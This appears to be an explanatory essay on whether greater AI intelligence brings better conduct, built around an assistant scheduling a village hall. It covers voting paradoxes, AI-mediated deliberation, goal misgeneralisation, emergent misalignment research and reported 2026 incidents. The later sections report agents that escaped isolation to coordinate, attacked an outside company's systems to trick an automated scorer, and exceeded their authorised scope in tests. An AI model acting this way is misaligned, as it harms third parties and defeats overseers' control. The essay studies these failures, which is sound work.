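People still choose reasonably in such cases. On the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, two options are on a par when it is reasonable to prefer either one. Other options can still be unreasonable, such as leaving the hall empty while all three groups stand outside. But two equally wise assistants could give Friday to different groups without either making a mistake.

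### Finding moral truth and being moved by it

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. A realist can agree with Berlin, since it might be true that several ways of using the hall are permissible. But realism also encourages a more ambitious hope, described in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018), that an AGI could discover moral facts by itself and use them to resolve conflicts between human values. The paper warns that if there are no such facts, or nobody can know them, the system might adopt arbitrary claims instead. Its example is an AGI that mistakes the Golden Rule for a moral fact. Applied literally at the hall, the rule would have the choir offer the teenagers choral music, because that is what the choir would want for itself.

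Better reasoning would resolve some disputes. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts. If the prayer group opposes games nights only because it expects damage, accurate repair records could change its mind. But Forethought doubts that even superintelligent advice would make people agree about everything else. People may agree as much as they do now only because humanity has done little moral reflection, and their views could move far apart as they reflect more. They might also choose AI advisers that share their assumptions, as politicians do with human advisers.

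*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) accepts that a superintelligent system could plausibly work out a moral truth, but says there is no obvious reason why the system would act on it. It would be guaranteed to do so only if three disputed doctrines were all true: moral realism, cognitivism (moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false) and internalism (making a moral judgement is in itself motivating). Forethought suggests that even if internalism is true, people may avoid learning moral truths that would move them to act against their own interests. An AI with a goal to protect might do the same.

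Some combinations of these views would contradict the orthogonality thesis but would not establish the alignment claim, because the moral truth might not favour humans. According to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), a very powerful utilitarian AI might conclude that replacing people is the most efficient way to increase pleasure. An AI that always treated rational beings as ends would not lie to people or kill them, but it wouldn't necessarily care whether they flourished.

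An AI's moral conclusions could also be hard to check. People can often verify a mathematical proof they could never have found. But if an AI announced a moral conclusion that contradicted everyone's considered judgement, they would have no comparable way to tell whether it was a discovery, an error or a manipulation.

### Thirty voters and no winner

Since the assistant can't look up the right answer, it might ask the members to vote. Suppose each group has ten members, who rank the uses of Friday evening as follows.

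| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choir | Rehearsal | Prayer | Youth club |
| Prayer group | Prayer | Youth club | Rehearsal |
| Youth club | Youth club | Rehearsal | Prayer |

The choir and the youth club both prefer a rehearsal to prayer, so rehearsal beats prayer by 20 votes to 10. The choir and the prayer group both prefer prayer to the youth club, so prayer beats the youth club 20–10. But the youth club beats rehearsal 20–10, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

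If the council votes between two options and then between the winner and the third, the option left out of the first vote wins. An assistant that set the order of voting could therefore choose the winner without lying.

A points system does no better. With two points for a first choice and one for a second, each option gets 30 points. No one, however clever, can break this tie fairly using the rankings alone, because the three options occupy symmetrical positions in them. Any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike must leave the options tied.

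In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a much more general result about procedures that turn individual rankings into a group ranking. He asked for a procedure that meets these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** it works whatever rankings people have.
- **Social ordering:** it always produces a ranking, never a circle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
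- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no single person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how the group ranks two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Arrow's theorem is that no procedure meets all these conditions "except in the very simplest of cases" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*). The problem arises once there are three options. Majority voting fails the social ordering condition, as the hall example shows. The points system always gives a ranking, sometimes with ties, but it violates independence. If the prayer group swaps its second and third choices, rehearsal gets 40 points and prayer gets 30. Rehearsal then moves ahead of prayer, although nobody has changed their mind about those two.

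The same swap ends the circle, since rehearsal now beats both other options 20–10. If we line up the options from quiet to loud, as prayer, rehearsal, youth club, each group now likes an option less the further it lies from its favourite in either direction. Rankings with this pattern are *single-peaked*, and majority voting on them never produces a circle. Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the rankings in Condorcet's paradox, like the original ones here, do not fit this pattern however the options are lined up. It would therefore be worth asking why the prayer group ranks rehearsal last. If its members wrongly believe the choir has hired a drummer, correcting them might produce a winner, but a correction won't help if they have a settled reason for their ranking.

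Arrow's theorem rules out a method that meets all these conditions for every possible set of rankings using only the rankings themselves. Greater intelligence cannot find such a method, because the proof covers every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of. The theorem does not imply that every vote results in a cycle or that no compromise is fair, and it implies nothing about moral truth.

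### What more information can repair

Rankings leave out how much people care. Suppose that every member also scores each use of the hall from 0 to 10, and that members of the same group give the same scores.

| Group | Rehearsal | Prayer | Youth club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choir | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Prayer group | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Youth club | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Total for all 30 members | 170 | 80 | 130 |

Rehearsal now wins clearly, and Arrow's theorem does not apply because the council is using more than rankings. But adding up the points makes sense only if a point means the same for a singer as for a teenager. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) calls that assumption questionable and adds that such systems tempt people to exaggerate. If the youth club's members give their own evening 10 and everything else 0, rehearsal falls to 140 and the youth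 club wins with 150.

A more intelligent assistant could detect some exaggeration, for instance by comparing the scores with how many people usually turn up. It would have more trouble weighing a singer's nerves before a concert against a teenager's lonely evening. It would also need a rule for combining the scores. It could add them up, which gives every point equal weight, or consider only the person who objects most, but choosing between these rules is a moral decision.

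Taking turns avoids comparing people's feelings. If each group has one Friday in three, everyone gets their first, second and third choice once. The council can draw lots to decide who goes first. But a group may need a particular Friday. A rehearsal is useless after the concert, and a prayer meeting for the dead may matter far more in the week of the funerals than a month later.

Side agreements can help when people care about different things. In an example from Forethought, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob agrees to start recycling if Annie stops littering. The choir could ask the youth club for this Friday and offer to pay for a trip in return. Each side only compares its own position with and without the deal, so they don't need a common scale of value. But both sides need something to offer, and the prayer group might refuse to sell an evening of worship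 at any price.

### Common ground

One possible standard of success is that the groups find something they can all endorse after deliberating. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system built for this purpose, the Habermas Machine. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

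Participants in small groups privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as in an election and returned the statements that ranked highest. Members ranked these and criticised the winner, and the system then revised it. Arrow's theorem applies to this election too, but the system can write new options that more people like, whereas the ballot about the hall has only three options.

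Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators had training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals, and neither their statements nor the machine's went through a round of criticism in this comparison. In the main experiments, Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, so a group split three to two scores 20. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups, unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among people who only read and rated each other's opinions. But in an exploratory analysis, opinions also converged when a human mediator's statement had won, so the effect may be due more to mediation than to AI.

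The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The researchers also held an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the United Kingdom. Support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%, but opinions on Brexit did not change.

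The experiments used language models that are now several generations old, and research with newer models has had mixed results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three divided a real charity budget. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, though it was already so high that it had little room to rise. People preferred having a facilitator and said it made the discussion more inclusive, but they did not take more equal turns. One kind of facilitator lowered the share for a women's charity by 5.5 percentage points. Facilitators often repeated unusual proposals in their summaries, which may have given those proposals extra weight.

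Ordinary conversations with AI may not bring opponents together either. In a study of 4,088 Americans, *DeliberationBench* (2026) found that talking to language models changed people's views. It found no evidence that this narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, although organised deliberation among citizens had narrowed it.

A more capable system would probably write statements that more people endorse, but people can endorse a statement without resolving their conflict. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse one because it fairly records a "settled disagreement." All three groups might sign a declaration that the hall belongs to everyone and still want it on the same Friday. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's deeper objection that Habermas did not think deliberation should be structured to produce consensus. A system that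 aims for agreement may also learn that wearing down objectors is quicker than addressing their objections.

### Fair bargains

Another standard is whether the parties could accept an arrangement if they bargained fairly. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a moral version, in which an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. The mathematician John Nash formalised bargaining in 1950. In his solution, the parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what each would have without a deal.

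Suppose the choir and the youth club are dividing twelve Fridays, and each values every Friday equally. Without a deal, the choir can sing in the church, which it considers as good as six Fridays in the hall. The youth club has nowhere else to go. If the choir gets c Fridays, the product is

(c − 6) × (12 − c),

which is largest when c = 9. The choir gets nine Fridays and the youth club three. If the choir had no alternative either, the first factor would be c and they would get six each.

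Nash's solution doesn't require comparing one party's points with another's, since doubling all of the youth club's values would leave the answer the same. But it gives more to the party with the better alternative if they can't agree. Before calculating anything, the council has to decide whether it is fair for the choir to get extra Fridays because it has access to a church.

Once the council has chosen fair conditions, a more intelligent system should do better by this standard. It could find trades that people overlook and anticipate objections that someone is too shy to raise. It might also negotiate skillfully for whoever employs it, which would make the bargaining less fair. And even if the teenagers would have accepted an agreement, they have not actually accepted it.

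### Who has the right to decide?

A more modest aim is a procedure that keeps the peace without agreement. People who will never agree on what matters most can still accept a rota, a lottery or a vote. Leibo and colleagues similarly think communities hold together without deep shared values. The procedure succeeds if the losers comply and take part again next time. Intelligence helps here too, because a good assistant could predict that a rota will break down in the concert season, or notice that the same group has lost four draws in a row and is starting to suspect the draws are rigged.

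But whether the losers have any duty to comply depends on the procedure's legitimacy, meaning its right to decide for them. A brilliant stranger who walked into the hall with the best possible timetable would have no such right, while the council's clerk might have it even with a worse one. The clerk's right would come from the council, and ultimately from the people the council answers to. The same issue arises in *Habermolt*, where AI representatives deliberate for people who lack the time. Even a representative that predicted the youth club's opinions perfectly would need the club's authorisation to speak for it.

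Such delegates are appealing because, as *Habermolt* (2026) points out, people in AI-mediated deliberation must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, however fast the mediator works.

People's acceptance of a procedure is poor evidence that it has this right. In the charity experiment, Parisi and colleagues found that participants trusted the process more under the same conditions in which the facilitators influenced the result. A very persuasive system could win acceptance for almost any timetable. Secrecy makes this worse. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that the opacity of language models can undermine the legitimacy of what they produce. Some people are also wary from the start. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it.

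Raz, who devised the example of the lawyer and the clarinettist, also had a theory of authority that gives ability a larger role. He thought an authority is normally legitimate if people would act more in line with the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgement. This may give a patient good reason to defer to a doctor. The three groups might likewise have reason to defer to an assistant that knew far more than they did about noise, safety and who needs the hall.

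Raz added that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly, and how neighbours share their evenings is plausibly one of them. His argument for deference is also weaker where the options are on a par, because the assistant then has no better answer to offer. Picking one could still spare the groups a quarrel, but a coin toss could do the same.

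## Whether good conduct survives a change of context as ability grows

Suppose the three groups do authorise the assistant to divide up the hall, because it has treated them fairly for a year. They have only seen how it behaves in ordinary weeks with its present abilities, so they don't know how it will behave after a fatal accident, or how a more capable version will behave once the council installs one. According to the alignment claim, a general intelligence would keep acting for their benefit in both cases. Researchers have studied simple agents, retrained language models and real incidents in which capable systems behaved badly.

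### A coin in the wrong place

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early demonstration with the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which earns a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the trained agent still dodged enemies competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

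They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one rewarded in training. An agent that fell into the first pit would also have missed the coin, but through lack of ability.

To separate the two cases formally, they compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ. On the first explanation, the agent is pursuing some goal, and the probability of its path is

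p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible goals R.

Here η(R) is how plausible the goal R seemed beforehand, and p(τ | R) is how likely the path is for an agent with that goal. The second explanation is that the agent follows a fixed rule with no goal, and p_device(τ) is the path's probability averaged over such rules in the same way. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low but the first explanation makes the path more probable than the second does. The same quantities indicate which goal the agent is pursuing. If a dash to the far wall is ten times as likely for an agent that aims to go right as for one that aims for the coin, and both goals seemed equally plausible beforehand, the odds after the dash are ten to one that the agent aims to go right.

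Measuring how often the agent got the coin would have partly hidden the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that in a later version of the experiment, a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time and the trained agent did only 3.6 percentage points better, perhaps just because it was better at avoiding monsters. Similarly, a rent-maximising assistant could treat the groups fairly on many Fridays, as long as fairness happened to bring in the most rent.

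The agent's behavior was understandable, because going right and getting the coin led to the same reward on every training level, so nothing in its experience indicated which one the researchers wanted. When they placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *CoinRun* also describes a different agent that kept learning on the new levels without rewards and would turn back for a coin it had missed.

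In other cases the agent did have the information it needed. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following it, although it could observe that it was losing points and a person in its place would soon have stopped.

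In another of their games, agents collected apples for points and could pick up shields against monsters. Some agents trained only on short games, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer games, they kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on longer games did not have this problem. Similarly, an assistant that had managed the hall only during a period of mourning might go on cancelling games nights for months after the mourning had ended.

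Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system is capable of the intended task in the new setting. Their provisional test is whether a better prompt or a little more training would quickly make it succeed. Like the middle view, their definition therefore assumes that a system can have an ability without using it for the intended purpose.

Greater ability does not necessarily make an agent's good conduct survive a change of context. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that predicts the results of its possible actions and scores them. Better predictions would normally prevent blunders, but if the scoring is biased, they also help the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently.

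### Bad code and bad character

Unlike these game-playing agents, which had learned nothing about people, language models have learned a great deal about them. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered that training can change a language model's conduct far beyond the subject of the training, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence as a way to make money quickly (described in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

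Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o was asked for ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a reasoning model for incorrect answers without giving it any bad examples.

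They then looked for changes inside GPT-4o with a method that breaks a network's activity down into separate features. Strengthening one especially influential feature, which they named the "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the retrained models. After the training on insecure code, further training on just 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment.

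Domingues and colleagues tested whether such training changes conduct without reducing ability. They trained eight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training. If r is how often a model misbehaved before training and r′ is how often it did afterwards, their measure is

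Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

The score is the share of the possible deterioration that took place. A model that went from deceiving in 60% of answers to deceiving in 80% would score 0.5, because its deception rate rose by 20 of a possible 40 percentage points. The table also gives the average change on three tests of ability: multiple-choice science questions, arithmetic problems and following instructions.

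| Model | Average shift towards misconduct (Δ) | Shift towards deception | Change in ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

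Most of the models behaved noticeably worse while their ability hardly changed. Ministral is less clear, since some of its apparent misconduct may just reflect lost competence. Misconduct did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The two newest models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, changed least on average, but this is weak evidence that newer models are more stable. Gemma 4 still became much more deceptive, and the training method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8 because it left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched. Each result also comes from a single training run.

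### Are values and knowledge entangled?

These experiments can be read as evidence that intelligence and values are separable. Researchers changed the models' values with a small amount of training, and the models could still do arithmetic. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a finer separation. Suppressing a persona-related pattern of activity during training reduced broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model still learned the narrow coding skill. Suppressing a random pattern reduced misalignment only to 4.4%.

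The opposite reading is based on how widely the effect spread. If values and knowledge were separate inside a model, training on bad code should have affected only its code, but it affected other behaviour too. The models seem to have drawn on what they had learned about the kind of character who would write such code. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that harmful training strengthened features connected with manipulation, mockery and role play, and weakened features connected with refusal, empathetic language and responses to a crisis. These changes would make an assistant especially bad at helping a town in mourning.

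*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) presents evidence that the training can also damage social understanding. Models answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people. After training on insecure code, the share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after training on secure code. Its answers in the role of the same person also became less consistent. Yet GPT-4o answered all 300 questions correctly in a simple test of following instructions, and none of the four models showed a detectable loss of general knowledge, even though GPT-4.1's alignment score fell from 93 to 42 out of 100.

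An assistant with this problem might still solve equations but portray every member of the prayer group as a zealot. This supports a limited link between good conduct and the understanding claim. Training on secure code also made the answers more extreme and less consistent, so part of the damage came from the retraining itself. Answering a questionnaire in the role of a person is also different from recognising what that person wants.

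In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt that the models switch to an evil character. They used the model's internal activity before the harmful training to measure how similar 822 test questions were to the training data. The less similar a question was, the less harmful the answer tended to be after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance from the training data and harmfulness. Models that were only told to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Rewriting the training data from advice to code, or from code to advice, reduced misalignment by about half on average, although the content stayed the same.

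On this account, bad conduct spreads to situations that resemble the training, but people may struggle to tell which situations do. A council that tested its assistant with a written questionnaire might therefore miss misconduct that appeared only when the assistant handled bookings through code.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to. The experiments mostly link one kind of bad conduct to another, such as careless code to unethical advice. They do not show that a model must lose much ability when its conduct gets worse. A model's values can therefore be linked to one another, and to its picture of human characters, while remaining fairly independent of its skill at mathematics or planning. This refutes the idea that high ability guarantees good conduct, but it does not settle which combination of ability and conduct ordinary training tends to produce.

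### Incidents and tests in 2026

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity tasks. Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

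Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But METR also found that agents joined despite recognising that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks.

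The agents were quite considerate of one another. They developed rules for claiming ownership of shared work, asking others to wait and vetoing plans. Some apologised for causing false alarms. Others ran experiments that could help only the agents still working, at some risk to their own scores, and one called this altruistic. They did not always respect their own rules, and one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. Still, they often cooperated effectively, so a general inability to handle norms is unlikely to explain the attack.

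One agent refused to join. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a discussion of the report on the website LessWrong, the agent judged the activity malicious. So it was at least possible for an agent in that situation to recognise the problem.

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse much of the material. They did not establish why the models had these tendencies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists open questions, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

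Based on the incident, OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its authority. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted declarations of AGI in September, did so 0% of the time. This could be real progress, but a rate of zero is hard to interpret without the sample size. A model with a true rate of 3% would still complete 100 independent runs without a failure about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05).

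The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, got a less reassuring result from simulated cybersecurity tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed attacks on targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, cites a rate of up to 12% for tests where it was unclear whether the internet was in scope.

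Astra's higher figure could reflect greater ability as well as a worse tendency. A system completes an attack only if it attempts one and succeeds, so

P(completes) = P(attempts) × P(succeeds, if it attempts).

Suppose Sol and Astra each attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and Sol succeeded in 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%. Sol would complete attacks in about 6% of runs and Astra in about 29%, even though they were equally inclined to attack. The greater ability would still make that tendency more dangerous, just as a skilful assistant that tries to read the choir's private messages does more harm than a clumsy one.

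The two tests of Astra do not contradict each other, because good conduct in one setting need not carry over to another. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct. Flags for less serious misconduct were almost exactly as common as before, which the LessWrong post takes as a sign that training removed particular faults without correcting their cause. That is possible, but a reduction in serious misconduct would be welcome whatever its cause. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what these evaluations reveal about its behaviour elsewhere.

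In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This shows that a newer model does not automatically keep the good conduct of an older one, though the tests may also have become harder.

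Anthropic rates the misalignment risk of its own model, Claude Opus 5.5, as "low" in the system card, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks. This overall judgement of risk can't be compared with a failure rate in a test designed to provoke failures.

### Not knowing, misapplying and overriding

A system that breaks a norm, at the hall or elsewhere, may not know the norm, may misapply it, or may see what it requires and do something else.

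| Failure | Example | Would better understanding help? |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing | The assistant has not heard about the accident and confirms the games night | Yes, it could ask or find out |
| Misapplying | It knows about the mourning but cancels a quiet meeting for grieving teenagers as if it were a party | Yes, it could see the difference |
| Overriding | It knows that the games night will hurt the families but confirms it to collect the rent | Not necessarily |

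On the middle view, only the first two count against a system's intelligence. The third is a fault in its values, unless it comes from poor self-control, since Google DeepMind's taxonomy includes self-control as part of intelligence.

The agent that missed the coin comes closest to failing out of ignorance, because its training never distinguished the two goals. The agent that followed a bad guide had evidence that the guide was bad but did not use it, so a more intelligent agent would probably have done better.

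Not knowing what was allowed may also explain part of an incident in the UK institute's tests in July. OpenAI reports that the instructions identified which simulated networks the agents could attack, but did not state exactly how they could use the open internet. GPT-5.6 Sol then took two unauthorised actions, and the institute thinks this gap in the instructions may have contributed. A considerate person might have asked before acting, but clearer instructions might also have prevented the actions.

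The Hugging Face attack looks more like overriding, since agents recognised that it was out of scope and joined anyway. Many had also tried to make their cheating look legitimate, probably because they expected someone to object. But some of it may have been misapplication. One agent reasoned that it could use certain credentials because the other agents had not prohibited it, so it looked for a norm but in the wrong community. An agent can also write that something is out of scope without understanding that the rule protects other people, just as a player can know that a move is against the rules but think of it only as a risk of losing points.

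A single failure rate can hide such differences. Let k be the probability that a system knows a norm, a the probability that it applies it correctly if it knows it, and o the probability that it overrides it after seeing what it requires. If it behaves well only when it gets through all three stages, its failure rate is

F = 1 − k · a · (1 − o).

The next table uses invented figures for an older assistant and a more capable replacement.

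| | Older assistant | Newer assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the norm (k) | 90% | 99% |
| Applies it correctly (a) | 90% | 99% |
| Overrides it (o) | 10% | 25% |
| Failures from not knowing | 10% | 1% |
| Failures from misapplying | 9% | 1% |
| Failures from overriding | 8.1% | 24.5% |
| All failures | 27.1% | 26.5% |

The newer assistant seems slightly better behaved overall, but most of its failures are now deliberate, and teaching it more about the town would prevent very few of them. Language models already predict many everyday norms well, so the share of failures that come from overriding known norms may well grow even if the tendency to override them does not.

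### Does generality make good conduct harder to guarantee?

Some researchers think the difficulty comes from general intelligence itself. *General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment* summarises a 2025 journal article, which argues that a general intelligence must explore, adapt and develop goals by itself to cope with situations its designers did not foresee. This may lead it to views and behaviour that diverge from human norms. The summary calls such divergence "not a design flaw, but a logical consequence" of open-ended intelligence, and recommends ongoing supervision rather than reliance on strict control.

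A related preprint, *The General Constraining Arguments of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), is more cautious. It argues that, under some reasonable assumptions, systems approaching general intelligence will at some stage be able to form their own views, intentions and objectives, and that people then cannot rule out losing control. This is much weaker than predicting that people will lose control, but it is a good reason not to promise that they won't.

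The weak point in the argument is the step from flexible goals to different ultimate goals. An assistant free to invent new ways of sharing the hall might set itself the goal of mapping everyone's working hours, and still do so for the groups' benefit. People also explore and form goals throughout their lives, and most continue to care about their friends. The argument needs a further reason why exploration would change a system's ultimate goals.

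*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that a system forms its own goals. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes unreliable once people treat it as a target. Heylighen gives the example of teachers who prepare pupils for a test but neglect their understanding. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously*, training errors guarantee some deviation from the objective developers specify, and no formal objective fully captures what they want. With enough optimisation, these gaps can lead to serious failure, and nobody can predict the point at which that will happen. The paper therefore calls for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems.

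Suppose the council trains the assistant to minimise complaints. A weak assistant can do this only by treating people better, but a stronger one may find it easier to make complaining difficult. This shows that greater ability can make the measure fail and conduct worse, but not that every deviation grows into a disaster. The council could notice that the youth club had stopped complaining and change the target.

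On the other hand, a system that understands context should need less instruction to behave well. A developer could tell it to be considerate without listing every situation in which music might offend someone. If its training was consistent with two goals, it could work out which one people probably meant, or ask. Wang and colleagues' success with a few hundred harmless examples also suggests that good conduct can spread as readily as bad conduct.

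Heylighen is even more optimistic. He argues that a language model gets its goals from its users' requests and has no drive of its own to survive or dominate, so the real task is to make it apply the values it has learned intelligently. The Hugging Face incident fits his account of where goals come from better than his view of the remaining task. The agents' aim came from the tasks that people had set them, and they needed no wish for power to cause harm. But many of them apparently recognised the boundary before they crossed it. People can also understand others without caring about them, so a better grasp of context would remove only some causes of bad conduct.

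An agent that keeps trying after a setback will solve more hard problems, but the same persistence may lead it to cheat when a task is impossible by legitimate means. OpenAI called the main model in the attack the "highly-persistent internal model". Training for persistence could therefore improve ability but worsen conduct unless developers also train the agent to stop.

Both arguments could be correct, because greater understanding might improve a system's ordinary conduct while greater freedom and skill make its rare failures harder to predict and more serious. That may be why Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, wants expectations about AGI safety to change along with the prevailing vision of AGI. A council can reasonably use an assistant without a guarantee that it will never fail, provided its failures are limited and reversible. The council would need much stronger evidence before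 giving the assistant powers that nobody could take back.

### An experiment to separate the arguments

Comparing Sol with Astra cannot settle the dispute, because the two models differ in training as well as ability. Researchers would need a family of models of increasing ability that had all received the same training in good conduct. They could then have each model manage halls in invented towns with norms unfamiliar to all the models. In some towns, the assigned task would be impossible without breaking a norm.

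The researchers would vary how much information the models get about the context, from a bare list of bookings to a full account of the town's customs and the reasons behind them. Separately, they would vary how much freedom the models have to explore and set their own intermediate goals. In each case, one copy of the model would state the relevant norm, a second would judge whether a particular action breaks it, and a third would manage the hall. The copies are separate so that the questions about the norm don't prompt the third to follow it.

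If generality makes good conduct harder to guarantee, we would expect more capable models to override norms more often, especially when they have a lot of freedom, even though they can state and apply the norms correctly. If understanding makes good conduct easier to train, we would expect total failures to become rarer as ability grows, with no increase in overriding. Overriding might instead depend mainly on freedom and hardly at all on ability, in which case developers could reduce it by restricting what a system may do without making it less intelligent.

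More capable models might also be better at recognising a test. Researchers could partly correct for this by mixing the towns with ordinary work and by checking whether misconduct is more common when a model shows no sign of suspecting an evaluation. Detecting changes in rare failures would take many runs, roughly 24,000 per model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in overriding from 0.1% to 0.2% at the usual level of statistical significance. A large company could run that many, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the attack on Hugging Face.
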